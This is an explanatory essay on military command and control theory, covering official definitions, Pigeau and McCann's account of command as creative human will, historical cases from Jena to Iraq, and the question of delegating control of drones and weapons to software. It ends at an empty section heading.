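# Command and control in military theory, and the division between human command and machine control

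## What do "command" and "control" mean?

Command and control (C2) is the military's term for directing its own forces. Command is the authority to direct forces, with the intent and responsibility that go with it. Control consists of the structures and processes that coordinate, monitor and correct those forces. In *Command and Control is Alive and Well*, an article in the online strategy journal The Strategy Bridge, British Army officer Steve Cornell writes that command creates focus by bringing the parts of an organisation together around a goal, while control keeps those parts aligned.

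Command can work even when control fails. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the USS Liberty, a naval reconnaissance ship, to move farther from the coast. *Rethinking Command & Control* (Curts and Campbell, 2006) recounts that five high-priority messages went out over the Pentagon's worldwide command network, and none reached the ship for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli aircraft and patrol boats had attacked it, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans. Command had worked in the sense that people with the authority to move the ship had decided to move it, but control had failed because their decision didn't reach the ship in time.

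### Commanders, staffs and orders

A commander is the person a military formally puts in charge of a body of forces, and is responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018) makes this responsibility central to its account of command. A staff is the group of officers and specialists who work for a commander. They collect information, work out options, write the orders and track what happens afterwards, but the commander makes the decisions. An echelon is a level in the hierarchy. A company belongs to a battalion, a battalion to a brigade and a brigade to a division, so nearly every commander is also a subordinate.

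An order is an instruction that a subordinate has a duty to carry out. Under the American field regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) reprints in part, an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". It was to contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority and nothing more. If the situation might change before the order arrived, the writer was to stress the objective and leave the means open.

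A course of action is one possible way of doing a task, with enough detail about which units will move where, and with what tactics, for a commander to compare it with others. NATO's official glossary, *AAP-06* (2019), defines it as an option from which planners then develop a detailed plan. Typically the staff draws up several, the commander picks one, and the staff turns it into orders. Proposing and deciding were therefore separate jobs long before anyone suggested that software might do the proposing.

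### The official definitions

The US Department of Defense defines command and control (C2) as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces placed under that commander, to carry out a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for members of Congress, explains this as the way the department makes operational decisions. An older version of the definition still appears in NIST's *Command and Control*, an entry in a US government glossary. It has a second sentence, which says that commanders perform these functions through an arrangement of people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures, which they use in planning, directing, coordinating and controlling forces. Roughly, the first sentence describes command and the second describes control, but the second lists "controlling" as one of the arrangement's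 uses without explaining what it is.

The separate American definitions of command and control do not settle what the terms mean. Notes to *MCDP 6*, the U.S. Marine Corps manual on the subject, quote the Pentagon's joint dictionary of the time. The dictionary defined command as the lawful authority that comes with rank or assignment. This covered the use of resources, the planning, organising, directing, coordinating and controlling of forces, and the health, welfare, morale and discipline of the troops. It defined control as "physical or psychological pressures" applied so that a person or group would respond as directed, which reads more like coercion than coordination. A later definition, which Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* takes from joint doctrine (the doctrine common to all the US services), limits command to the authority that a commander lawfully exercises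 over subordinates to assign missions.

NATO's glossary defines command and control separately. Command is the authority that a member of the armed forces holds "for the direction, coordination, and control of military forces". Control is the authority that a commander exercises over "part of the activities of subordinate organizations", or of other organisations not normally under that commander. It includes responsibility for implementing orders.

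In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Pigeau and McCann, who had worked on the subject for years at a Canadian defence laboratory, called the official definitions "circular and redundant". The entry for command contained the word control, the entry for control relied on ideas from the entry for command, and the entry for C2 was a longer restatement of the entry for control. If the definition of control is substituted into the definition of command, command becomes the authority to direct forces, to coordinate them, and to exercise a commander's authority over part of what they do. Since a commander is presumably someone who has command, a reader who knows neither word will not learn either from these definitions.

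They were reading NATO's 1988 glossary, whose wording Curts and Campbell reproduce. By the 2019 edition, the entry for command had changed "an individual" of the armed forces to "a member", and the entry for control had hardly changed, so the complaint still applies. The 2019 glossary no longer has an entry for command and control itself, only one for a "command and control system", which it defines as whatever enables commanders to exercise command and control. *Mapping of C2* (2020), a project of NATO's centre of excellence for C2 (C2COE), located the only agreed definition in a separate glossary for communication and information systems. It dates from June 2017, and the centre found it "remarkable" that NATO had not carried it into doctrine.

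The circularity perhaps matters less for a glossary than Pigeau and McCann suggest. The two NATO entries differ in extent. Command covers the whole of a force, while control covers part of its activities and can extend to units that belong to someone else. That difference is useful to officers arguing over who may send a frigate where. It is much less useful for sorting decisions by kind, because both entries describe a commander exercising authority. Taken literally, NATO's wording would make "machine control" a strange phrase, since giving a machine control would mean giving it some of a commander's authority.

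Pigeau and McCann believe that "command and control" came into use in the 1960s along with information technology. They rely on the historian Alan English's observation that General Slim, lecturing on higher command to an American staff college in 1952, spoke at length about command and headquarters but never used the word "control". One lecture is thin evidence, but it fits the October 1962 date of the Pentagon directive for a "World-Wide Military Command and Control System", which Curts and Campbell cite. By then, engineers had their own precise meaning for "control".

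### What a thermostat does, and what an army adds

In engineering, control means using feedback to hold a quantity near a chosen value. A household thermostat is the standard example. Someone sets a goal, say 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the room's temperature repeatedly, switching the heating on when it is below 20 and off when it reaches 20. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction reduces the difference between the measurement and the goal. The thermostat has no way to check whether 20 degrees is a sensible goal.

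Much military work relies on feedback, as a thermostat does. A ship with orders to stay two miles ahead of a convoy measures its distance, compares it with two miles and changes speed. The Strategy Bridge applies the same idea to whole units, arguing that a commander who does not know where a unit is or what it is doing has probably lost its contribution to the mission. The U.S. Marine Corps manual goes further and presents all of command and control as a loop, in which people observe the situation, orient themselves to it, decide, act, and observe the results. A thermostat has no equivalent of the "orient" step, which involves working out what the observations mean. People can disagree about that even when they are looking at identical readings.

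Pigeau and McCann treat engineering control as only a subset of military control, which also includes people, facilities, procedures and many arrangements made in advance. Plans fix who will do what and in which order. Standard operating procedures give a ready response to recurring situations, which saves time and lowers risk. Rules of engagement state when, and against whom, troops may use force. Organisation settles who reports to whom. A thermostat reacts once the temperature differs from its setting, whereas these arrangements shape behaviour beforehand, and some forbid corrections that would otherwise work. Sinking every vessel that came near would keep a convoy safe, for example, but no lawful rules of engagement would permit it. Pigeau and McCann point out that adopting any structure rules out others that might have suited the problem better. They count even the chain of command as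 a control structure, so command, in their account, is almost entirely a creative human act.

A control loop can also fail because it has too few responses for its surroundings. The Strategy Bridge cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that only variety can absorb variety. If *V(D)* is the number of different disturbances that may strike a system and *V(R)* is the number of different responses its regulator has, full control requires *V(R)* to be at least as large as *V(D)*. A thermostat wired only to a heater can turn it on or off, which helps on a cold night but not in a heatwave. An enemy who studies your responses and invents new disturbances makes *V(D)* grow as the fight goes on. The article infers that control in war is largely an illusion and that the word should be dropped.

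The article's main case is Operation Anaconda, in Afghanistan in 2002. American forces concentrated every available means of surveillance on one small area, yet they badly underestimated the enemy's numbers, misplaced their positions and missed heavy artillery in plain view. Human observers on the ground then found the errors, but the operation went ahead on the old picture. In the thermostat's terms, the measurement was wrong, and a better one led to no correction. The failure to correct seems to count against the article's conclusion, because the operation lacked a working feedback loop. Ashby's law gives good reason to doubt that any fixed set of responses can manage a battle, but much less reason to doubt that one can keep a ship two miles ahead of a convoy.

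### A convoy and a strait

Suppose a commander must escort a convoy of merchant ships and, as a second priority, search a strait. The available units are an Air Force drone and a Navy unmanned boat.

Some of the decisions seem to count as command under almost any definition. Somebody has to decide whether the convoy matters more than the strait, whether the strait is worth searching, whether finishing the search would justify losing the boat, and whether either craft may open fire. If a merchant ship sinks, a particular person will have to answer for these choices.

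Other decisions look like control. The boat needs a route and a speed. The drone has to keep its distance from the convoy, report its position and turn for home before its fuel runs low. In each case someone has already set the goal, an instrument can measure how far the machine is from it, and the correction is routine.

Another decision is which craft gets which task. If the boat is too slow to keep up with the convoy, it takes little more than arithmetic to assign the drone to escort and the boat to search. But suppose the boat can keep up, the drone sees farther, and only the boat can put itself between an attacker and a merchant ship. The right assignment then depends on what the commander meant by "escort", and the order may not have made that clear.

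Command and control are harder to tell apart once the operation is under way. Suppose the boat is with the convoy and the drone is halfway through the strait when an unknown vessel turns towards the merchant ships. Moving the drone from the search to the escort could be seen as pure feedback, because protection has fallen below the level the commander wanted and the move restores it. It could also be seen as a decision to abandon a task that the commander had ordered. The ranking of the tasks puts the convoy first, but it does not set how much of one task to give up for another, so it leaves open whether a slightly safer convoy is worth the loss of the entire search.

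The official definitions differ on whether giving the drone a new task is command or control. In the joint doctrine that Air University cites, command is the authority to assign missions, so the new task is command. NATO's wording describes control as authority over part of what a subordinate unit does, so the task could equally count as control, though an engineer might call it a correction.

A 2020 study sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed an answer as part of "mosaic warfare", the agency's concept of a force made of many small units that commanders can quickly recombine. People would set the aims, tasks and limits, and software would match forces to the tasks and propose how to carry them out. The study calls this human command and machine control. In the example, the commander would state the two tasks, their priority and the acceptable risk, and the software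 would suggest what the drone and the boat should do. Pigeau and McCann had warned in 2002 that an automated system with authority cannot take responsibility for using it, and that the human commander may remain responsible while having less authority. Whether this warning applies here depends on whether matching units to tasks was control in the older sense or a part of command that the proposal gives to software.

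## How have commanders dealt with uncertainty?

The commander in the convoy example knew where the drone, the boat and the unknown vessel were. Commanders have rarely known that much, and for most of history they were often unsure where their own troops were.

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, thinks that most reports in war are false or doubtful. In *On War*, he tells officers to judge reports by how probable they are. He thinks an inexperienced officer is lucky when reports contradict one another, because he then has to examine them. The officer is in more danger when several false reports agree. Fear makes this worse, since people believe bad news more readily than good.

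Even a commander with good information has to deal with what Clausewitz called friction: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compared it to the experience of a traveller who expects an easy last stretch, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. A battalion looks like a single object on paper, but it consists of individuals, any one of whom can delay it. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

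The historian Eugenia Kiesling (2001) points out that Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war", which is often credited to him, and that he gave fog little weight in his argument. In his chapter on friction, fog is weather that hides the enemy or delays a report. Better sensors would not remove friction, because a battalion can still get stuck in the mud when its commander has a perfect picture of the battlefield. In *Commanders, Complexity and the limits of Modern Battlespace Visualization*, the Canadian colonel Christian Rousseau argues that even a perfect picture would help a senior commander only a little, because every action in war creates new uncertainty.

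### Process more information, or need less

The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), described the history of command as "an endless quest for certainty". How certain a commander can be depends on the information available and on the task, since harder tasks need more information. An organisation with too little information can process more, which means adding channels of communication and enlarging its headquarters, or it can arrange itself and the task so that it needs less. The most promising way to reduce the need is to divide the task and give each part to a force that can handle it more or less alone.

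Dividing a command can greatly reduce the number of options each person has to consider. Suppose a headquarters has 12 units and 4 tasks, and any unit can go to any task. There are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, possible assignments. If the commander gives two subordinates 6 units and 2 tasks each, each subordinate has only 2^6, or 64, assignments to consider. But neither can send a unit to help with the other's tasks, even when that would be the best use of it.

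Van Creveld thought that dividing a task among semi-independent units had usually worked better than expanding headquarters, whatever the technology of the day. A bigger headquarters takes longer to reach decisions and needs more information just to run itself. It also tends to gain certainty at the expense of subordinates, who have to spend time reporting and waiting for permission. *Command in War worth another look*, an officer's article on the U.S. Army's website, also concludes that successful commanders delegate decisions, even though information and specialised staffs encourage centralisation.

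A force divided into self-contained units still needs control. Van Creveld favored such units and wanted decisions made at the lowest possible level, but he also wanted regular reporting in both directions, informal contacts alongside the official ones, and a headquarters that actively sought information. He called this last practice the "directed telescope". Napoleon, for example, sent trusted officers to see for themselves what the routine reports left out.

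### Four commanders and what they knew

On 13 October 1806, near Jena in central Germany, Napoleon was convinced that the Prussians were about to withdraw, according to Age of Revolution's *Prussian Honor*, and he hoped to catch them on the move. He mistook the troops in front of him for their main army. They belonged to a secondary force, which World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Jena-Auerstedt* puts at 45,000 men. The main army of 65,000 was farther north, marching towards a single French corps under Marshal Davout.

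Napoleon had decided where his corps should go and had left the fighting on that flank to Davout. A corps had its own infantry, cavalry, artillery and staff, so Davout could fight a whole battle without further orders. He won one at Auerstedt on 14 October with about 27,000 men, while Napoleon beat the smaller force at Jena. Marshal Bernadotte had similar freedom and used it badly. History of War's *Battle of Auerstädt, 14 October 1806* describes an order that let him march with Davout if the two were together, though the order added that Napoleon hoped he would be at Dornburg. Bernadotte stuck to his earlier plan and spent the day marching between the two battles, joining neither. Van Creveld thought the campaign showed that a well-organised army could win even when its commander didn't know about the day's main battle.

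Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, deliberately dispersed his forces. In 1866 he used several railway lines at once to bring three armies to the Austrian frontier quickly, which left them far apart. He telegraphed them from Berlin to advance into Bohemia and converge, but left the marches and most of the fighting to the army commanders. The telegraph suited orders of this kind. Robert Citino explains in *Beyond Fire and Movement* that its fixed lines made it nearly impossible to direct a moving offensive or control scattered masses of troops.

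Late on 2 July Moltke learned that the Austrians were in front of the Elbe and that one of his armies was preparing to attack them. He made one large decision, to bring the whole Second Army against their flank. A rider carried the order through the night, and the army arrived the next day in time to decide the battle of Königgrätz. Moltke later wrote, in a remark that Rousseau cites, that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The German tradition of mission-type orders, which give the aim and leave the means to the subordinate, owes much to him.

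British generals at the Somme in 1916 tried to do without information by fixing events in advance. After a week of bombardment, the infantry were to advance on 1 July while the artillery moved its fire from one German line to the next at set times. The generals did this because telephone lines ended at the British trenches. Once the infantry entered no man's land, the generals depended on runners, signals and distant observers. They also didn't know how many Germans had survived in deep dugouts.

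The timetable left junior officers little to decide. It worked like heating that comes on at fixed hours, with no thermostat to adjust it. Where the infantry fell behind, the shelling moved on without them and the surviving Germans came up to fire. In the south the attack reached its objectives, but the army commander, Henry Rawlinson, did not push on past them. The British lost about 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing that day.

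In Vietnam, radios and helicopters let senior American commanders intervene in decisions that earlier generals had to leave alone. Pigeau and McCann quote van Creveld's description of a company commander in a firefight, with the battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander about a thousand feet above that, and the division commander higher still. None of the commanders overhead could see the fight as the company commander saw it. But commanders with helicopters didn't have to command this way. In November 1965, Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore landed with his first company at Landing Zone X-Ray and ran the battle from the ground.

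### How "control" joined "command"

Pigeau and McCann date the phrase "command and control" to the 1960s, but Wavell Room (2023), a British defence website, claims that nobody outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, paired the two words until the 1980s. The Pentagon's 1962 directive disproves this for the United States, though the later date may be more accurate for the British Army.

In 1958 the US Air Force began to operate SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of large computers for defending North America against bombers. The computers combined radar reports into one picture and calculated courses for interceptors. Officers at consoles judged which aircraft were hostile and chose what to send against them, so people still matched units to tasks, which the 2020 mosaic study proposed giving to software. By 1960 the Air Force had a Command and Control Development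 Division.

The term "control" on its own is older than these computers. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force collected reports from radar stations and ground observers, and group headquarters chose which squadrons to send up. Officers called controllers then steered the pilots by radio until the leader in the air saw the enemy and took over. In 1943 an American manual on air power used "command" and "control" in one sentence, calling for centralised control of aircraft and for command through the air force commander.

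Pigeau and McCann therefore seem roughly right about how the words "command" and "control" came to be paired, though their date seems a few years late. The words were paired because aircraft moved too fast for a commander to give an order and wait for a report. Someone on the ground had to keep correcting their course, and radar and radio had made that possible well before computers did.

### Boyd's loop and the value of speed

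John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, made speed central to thinking about command. He started from the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots beat MiG-15s that could outclimb them. Boyd attributed this to the F-86's better view and quicker controls, which let its pilot notice a change and switch manoeuvres sooner. In briefings from the 1970s onwards, he extended the idea to whole armies as the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the U.S. Marine Corps manual later adopted.

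In Boyd's account, the advantage comes from being faster than the opponent. If one side needs six hours to go round the loop and the other needs four, the faster side acts three times in twelve hours and the slower side twice. The slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, and in time it may no longer be able to make sense of the battle. Commanders had always valued speed, but Boyd treated it as a way to create uncertainty for the enemy as well as to cope with one's own.

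Boyd gave most weight to orientation, which he thought depended on people's experience and culture. A faster loop only leads someone who misunderstands the situation to make mistakes sooner. Boyd also distrusted close direction from above, and he ended a 1987 briefing by suggesting "appreciation and leadership" in place of "command and control".

An army also has many loops running at once. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* objects to designs that assume one common tempo for all of them, because each level of a hierarchy has its own natural rhythm. The difficulty shows in a US Army rule of thumb that each headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. If 24 hours are available and each headquarters takes its full third, the fifth level is left with 24 × (2/3)^4 hours, or about 4.7. If the top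 headquarters cuts its planning from eight hours to four, the fifth level gains only about 1.2 hours, because the levels in between still take their third.

### Does van Creveld's argument hold up?

Anthony King, a sociologist who studies armed forces, accepts van Creveld's basic idea that command is more a matter of organisation than personality in *Command in the Twenty-First Century* (2019). But he finds too little empirical detail in van Creveld's book and objects to its "ahistorical advocacy of mission command", the approach in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose the means. Van Creveld finds the same principle in Roman legions, Napoleon's marshals, Moltke's armies, German storm troops in the First World War and Israeli divisions in 1967.

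King is right about the label, because Davout fought alone after Napoleon misjudged where the enemy was, whereas Moltke planned to leave his army commanders room to decide. Treating both as the same method hides the difference between delegating a decision and losing touch with a subordinate. This criticism does less to weaken the argument about information, which depends only on the observation that self-contained units can carry on when headquarters is wrong or silent.

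Van Creveld's choice of cases is a more serious problem, because most of the decentralised armies he admires won their battles. During the battle of the Marne in September 1914, Moltke's nephew, who then led the German army, sent his two right-wing armies almost no orders. A gap opened between them, the French and British advanced into it, and the Germans retreated. Tight plans have also worked. At Hamel in July 1918, the Australian general John Monash planned a limited attack in detail, and his troops took their objectives in 93 minutes. The plan suited a short advance within range of the guns, which was much less than the British had attempted at the Somme.

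The air defence of Britain in 1940 is also evidence against a general rule that commanders should try to need less information. Fighter Command gathered far more information than any single squadron could have, and would have wasted scarce fighters without it. Radar could measure much of what mattered, and the aim was seldom in dispute. Neither is usually true on land, so van Creveld's preference for dividing the task has more support there.

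Commanders can sometimes share more information and delegate more decisions at the same time. Stanley McChrystal, who led US special operations forces in Iraq from 2003 to 2008, gave his units a shared picture of the fight and let them decide more for themselves. King quotes McChrystal's recollection of being woken to approve operations when he usually knew only what an officer had just told him. Waiting for his approval slowed operations and sometimes meant losing the target. King warns that this is a single, unusual command, described by the man who ran it. Still, it is some evidence that better information doesn't have to lead senior commanders to make more of the decisions themselves, as it did in the Vietnam War.

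## Is command a creative act that only humans perform?

McChrystal could delegate decisions to his units only because their members could work out what to do without being told. Pigeau and McCann built their theory of command on that ability. They began studying command in 1993, spent a year reading and interviewing commanders, and found so little agreement about the basic terms that they started over.

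They began by assuming that only humans command. In their view, only humans can solve complicated, unexpected problems, accept responsibility for success or failure, and strive to do better than satisfactory work. They thought this self-evident, and were surprised at how little effort anyone had put into working out what followed from it.

### Why control needs command

They define control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". A structure narrows a problem. There may be endless ways to cross a gap, for example, but once someone decides on a bridge, they only have to choose which one. Militaries narrow their problems with lists of units, databases of terrain, sensors and weapons. They then use processes, such as rules of engagement and standard procedures, to work within the narrowed problem.

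Narrowing a problem makes control efficient but less flexible. Designers of control systems have to assume typical resources, surroundings and enemies, and a more complex system has more of these assumptions built in. Pigeau and McCann rank equipment and software as the most rigid kinds of control. Plans and rules of engagement come next, and organisation and doctrine are somewhat more flexible.

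Curts and Campbell quote an American general's account of a 1996 exercise in which a command and control system stopped working because the licence for a piece of commercial software had expired. The company that sold the software could not get at the relevant code, and the programmer who wrote it had left. The staff found him in the phone book, a step that presumably no procedure prescribed, and he explained how the lockout worked.

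Pigeau and McCann define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", because somebody has to invent control and change it when it no longer fits. Since command does both, they argue that control should always be subordinate to it. Creativity in this sense includes acts that don't require genius, such as talking one's way through a checkpoint or finding another route home.

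Will, which they define as "diligent purposefulness", needs both motivation and opportunity. Their example of missing motivation is workers who protest by doing only what the rules require. These workers can still solve the small problems that no rule covers, but they no longer want to. Production suffers because most businesses depend on employees to solve such problems.

Opportunity means having the resources and the freedom to act. The chapter *Redefining Command and Control* (2000) quotes General Burns, who led a Canadian corps in Italy in the Second World War. He let his divisional commanders make their own plans, even when he thought he could improve on them, because he expected people to carry out their own plan with more vigour than a better one from above.

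### Commanding and controlling

Pigeau and McCann also separate the two as actions:

| Commanding | Controlling |
|---|---|
| Creating new structures and processes when necessary | Monitoring structures and processes that are already running |
| Starting and stopping control, and setting the conditions for doing so | Carrying out established procedures |
| Changing structures and processes when the situation demands it | Adjusting procedures according to an existing plan |

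The last row is the hardest to apply because the same action can be either command or control. Suppose the convoy's plan says that the drone must return from the strait if an unknown vessel comes within five miles of the merchant ships. An officer who recalls the drone for that reason is controlling. But if the vessel stays twenty miles ahead and starts dropping objects into the water, which the plan doesn't mention, recalling the drone is an act of command.

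Most acts combine command and control. When a soldier fires a rifle, deciding when to pull the trigger is commanding, while watching where the shots land and correcting the aim is controlling. If someone else tells the soldier exactly when to start and stop, that person commands and the soldier only controls.

Giving orders is not necessarily commanding. A platoon commander who passes the company commander's order unchanged to a sergeant is controlling, because nothing creative has happened. To command, the platoon commander would have to interpret the order and alter it to suit the situation. But a platoon commander might study the ground, decide that the order suits it, and pass it on word for word. If that judgement counts as command, nobody can identify command by comparing the orders received and given. If it doesn't count, an officer who makes a needless change is commanding, while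 one who sensibly leaves the order alone is not.

The rifle example has a different problem, which is that a first shot is not very inventive. Pigeau and McCann imagine the soldier asking whether the conditions are right, whether it is safe, and whether he is ready to accept responsibility for hitting or missing. The first shot seems to be an act of command because it starts something that a person must answer for. The example depends mostly on responsibility, but their definition of command mentions creativity and leaves responsibility out.

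They also do not restrict command to commanders. The most junior soldier can command, and so can a pilot alone in a fighter with nobody to give orders to. Their 2000 chapter quotes a wartime report on Private Haggard, who took charge during the raid on Dieppe in 1942 when no non-commissioned officer was leading. He organised an attack on a position that turned out to hold about 50 enemy soldiers with four machine guns.

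### Competency, authority and responsibility

If everyone can command, the theory has to explain how a general differs from a recruit. Pigeau and McCann explain the difference with three dimensions: competency, authority and responsibility.

Competency can be physical, intellectual, emotional or interpersonal, and they think militaries put much less effort into developing the emotional and interpersonal kinds. Authority can be legal, which a government grants through laws and regulations, or personal, which an officer earns from peers and subordinates. An officer with only legal authority can command only in a limited and rigid way.

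Responsibility also has two parts. Extrinsic responsibility is a person's willingness to be held accountable, both to superiors and to followers. Superiors can list everything a subordinate must answer for, but in this model the subordinate has no extrinsic responsibility until he or she accepts it. Intrinsic responsibility is the self-imposed obligation a person feels towards the mission. Pigeau and McCann consider it the most fundamental part of the model because it drives the creativity in their definition of command.

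At any given level of competency, authority and responsibility can combine in four ways:

- High authority with high responsibility gives maximal command, which is what a military wants from its senior officers.
- Low authority with low responsibility gives minimal command. The two are in balance, but the person has little scope to change anything.
- Low authority with high responsibility gives ineffectual command. The example is General Dallaire, who led the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda and felt deeply responsible for a mission he lacked the power to carry out.
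- High authority with low responsibility gives dangerous command, because nothing within the person restrains the use of power.

Authority and responsibility should both rise with competency. On a graph with one axis for each, the good combinations form a band from the recruit, who is low on all three, to the general, who is high on all three. Pigeau and McCann call this band the balanced command envelope. Too much authority overwhelms a recruit, and an expert who has too little gets bored. A small imbalance can help, as when an acting post pushes someone to learn the job.

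The envelope is a hypothesis, and the 2002 article reports no measurements to support it. The article leaves open whether the band is straight or curved, and it gives no common scale for comparing someone's authority with their willingness to answer for it. A military could therefore use the model to ask sensible questions about an appointment, but not to calculate who should get it.

### The warning about automation

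Pigeau and McCann apply the model to automated systems that take very fast offensive or defensive action, which militaries want for their speed and accuracy. A system that may act on its own has authority but cannot accept responsibility for what it does, which is dangerous command. Meanwhile, its human commander will still be expected to accept responsibility but has less authority than before, which is ineffectual command.

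The warning fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because if only humans command, a machine cannot be in a state of dangerous command or any other kind. It would be more consistent to describe the machine as a control process acting with authority that no responsible person is exercising at that moment.

It is also not obvious that a commander loses authority by letting a machine act, since commanders routinely delegate to people and keep the power to overrule them. Commanders do lose authority when the machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or when they cannot tell what it is about to do. The loss is much smaller when they set narrow limits and can stop the machine in time.

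The first half of the warning is stronger. When a commander delegates to a lieutenant, the lieutenant is answerable for the act and the commander for trusting the lieutenant with it. When the commander delegates to a machine, only the commander is answerable. A military can demote or imprison a lieutenant, but it is hard to see an equivalent for software, even if a program could produce a sentence accepting the blame.

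### Is the claim true by definition?

Because the definition of command includes the word "human", the claim that only humans command cannot be false. Even if a machine planned and directed a brilliant campaign, its work would not count as command under this definition. Pigeau and McCann openly state the assumption that only humans command, then say that their definition embodies it, and later call it an axiom.

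An axiom can be useful for building a theory, but it is not evidence that a machine is unfit for a particular job. Arguing that requires removing the word "human" from the definition and asking whether a machine could show "the creative expression of will". The answer depends on what counts as will, which Pigeau and McCann describe as reaching one's own decision and being determined to act on it despite opposition. Software can persist with a task despite obstacles, but somebody else usually sets the aim. Most soldiers are also given their aims, although a soldier can care about the aim or refuse it.

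Pigeau and McCann's definition of control raises a different difficulty, because it covers equipment, doctrine, military law and even the chain of command. There is a good case for including the chain of command, since people designed it, it outlasts any particular commander, and it limits what each commander may do. But it also gives commanders their authority to command, and NATO defines command as that authority. Under Pigeau and McCann's classification, Private Haggard was commanding, but a lawfully appointed general who follows every procedure may not be.

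The wording "devised by command" is also a problem because Pigeau and McCann say that legal authority comes from an agency outside the military, usually a government. Either legislators are commanding when they write military law, which is an odd use of the word, or some of the most important control structures were not devised by command. The chain of command seems better described as having two roles. It coordinates forces, which is control, and it establishes who may direct them, which most militaries would call command.

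### Would a creative machine be able to command?

An AI system that solves an open mathematical problem poses a difficulty for Pigeau and McCann's claim that only humans have the creativity that command requires. How serious the difficulty is depends on what creativity means.

The notes to Pigeau and McCann's article cite a well-known definition by the psychologist D. W. MacKinnon, in which creativity is a process marked by originality, adaptiveness and realisation. The idea must be new and address a problem, and someone must develop it fully. A correct proof of an open problem meets all three conditions, whether a person or a machine produces it. The same note mentions later accounts that also require intention and personal identity. A machine might not meet those requirements, but then the argument is no longer about whether it can solve new problems.

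Mathematics is an easier test of machine creativity than command is. The problem is usually stated precisely, and a proof is either valid or not. A commander may have to decide what the problem is while dealing with false reports and an enemy who is trying to mislead, and may never learn whether another choice would have worked better. A machine's proof would therefore count against the general claim that only humans are creative, but it would not show that a machine could improvise well in battle.

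Much of the theory would hold even if a machine could be creative. The idea that command is creative supports the view that a private can command, that relaying an order is control, and that too many rules damage a force. The warning about automation depends on responsibility, and would apply equally to an inventive machine and a simple one. A more creative machine could worsen the imbalance, because a commander would find it harder to predict the actions he or she had to answer for.

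### From creativity to common intent

Pigeau and McCann changed their emphasis over the years. Their papers of the 1990s defined control only as a way to manage risk, and in 1996 they defined command and control together as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action. In 2000 they summed up command as human will and control as technology. Their 2002 definition of control was much broader, covering laws and organisations, and added that control enables command.

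They developed this idea in a chapter of English's *The Operational Art* (2006), a Canadian collection on leadership and command. They define intent as an aim together with everything it implies. The commander states the explicit part and expects subordinates to understand the implicit part without being told. The implicit part includes the legal, professional and ethical limits that rule out solutions that would otherwise work.

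The chapter describes two ways to coordinate a force. In the first, a commander gives explicit instructions, which work well in familiar situations but generalise poorly to new ones. In the second, coordination emerges without direction, as it does among termites, which respond only to their immediate surroundings and have no idea of a larger purpose. Termites evolved this behaviour over a very long time, and the chapter treats emergent coordination as too uncertain for a military to rely on alone. People can coordinate better than termites because they can discuss a plan and think about its purpose, but they still need some explicit control.

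How much a commander has to spell out depends on what subordinates already know, how well they reason, and how committed they are. The chapter reports a study by Peder Beausang, who asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew high effort for the first four to six months and much less towards the end. Pigeau and McCann suggest that the commanders had grown confident that subordinates understood what they left unsaid. That is plausible, but the graphs record only the commanders' own estimates of their effort, not whether subordinates had understood.

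The 2006 chapter makes creativity less central. An inventive subordinate who has misunderstood the purpose may do more harm than an unimaginative one who has understood it. The chapter also accepts that not everyone can search quickly through possible solutions, and advises commanders to find those who can and put them in key positions. This qualifies the 2002 claim that everyone in uniform can command.

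Keith Stewart, who worked at the same Canadian laboratory, used common intent to explain why some forces cope better than others when orders stop arriving. *Mission command: Elasticity, equilibrium, culture, and intent* (2006) treats common intent as explicit intent plus the implicit intent relevant to the operation. In an invented example, a force needs 10 units of common intent to act safely. A centralised force has 9 explicit and 2 implicit, while a decentralised one has 4 explicit and 7 implicit, with another 3 implicit in reserve. If jamming halves the explicit part, the first force falls to 6.5, while the second can still reach 12 by drawing on its reserve. Intent has no actual unit of measurement, and Stewart's own scenarios are also theoretical.

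*Synthesized Command & Control*, an article on AI in warfare, proposes building a commander's intent and operational limits directly into AI systems, so that human authority does not depend on occasional intervention. This should be easiest with what the 2006 chapter calls explicit intent, because somebody has already put it into words. Implicit intent is harder to build in. Software might infer some of it from earlier orders, but the commander would need a way to check the inference before an error mattered.

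Other recent work also gives more weight to purpose than to creativity. In *Paradigm Shift Reassessing the raison d’être of Command and Control* (2025), a paper held by NATO's C2 centre, Luft and a co-author propose focusing less on definitions and more on how command and control enables "coherent, collective actions". The 1996 definition had already given it a similar purpose. *Evolution or Revolution*, which draws on cybernetics, the theory of feedback and regulation, suggests moving the emphasis from control to keeping the actions of many different participants purposeful.

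*If not C2 then what* (2024), a British government note, objects to the term "command and control" because the term implies that one commander controls everything in a system. The note calls this a dangerous misconception in operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. The criticism applies less to Pigeau and McCann, who expect control to fit the situation imperfectly and see dealing with the mismatch as the role of command.

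The main alternative to defining command by creativity is still to define it by authority. British Army doctrine uses the same authority-based definition as NATO. The Australian Army Research Centre's *To what extent has the theory and practice of military command changed* calls this definition insufficient for studying how command has changed, but concludes that the underlying theory has stayed the same, even though the practice may have changed. Defining command by authority is practical because a military may not learn who will be creative until something goes wrong, but it can appoint a commander before an operation begins, when it has to know who is in command.

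## How does US doctrine separate command from control?

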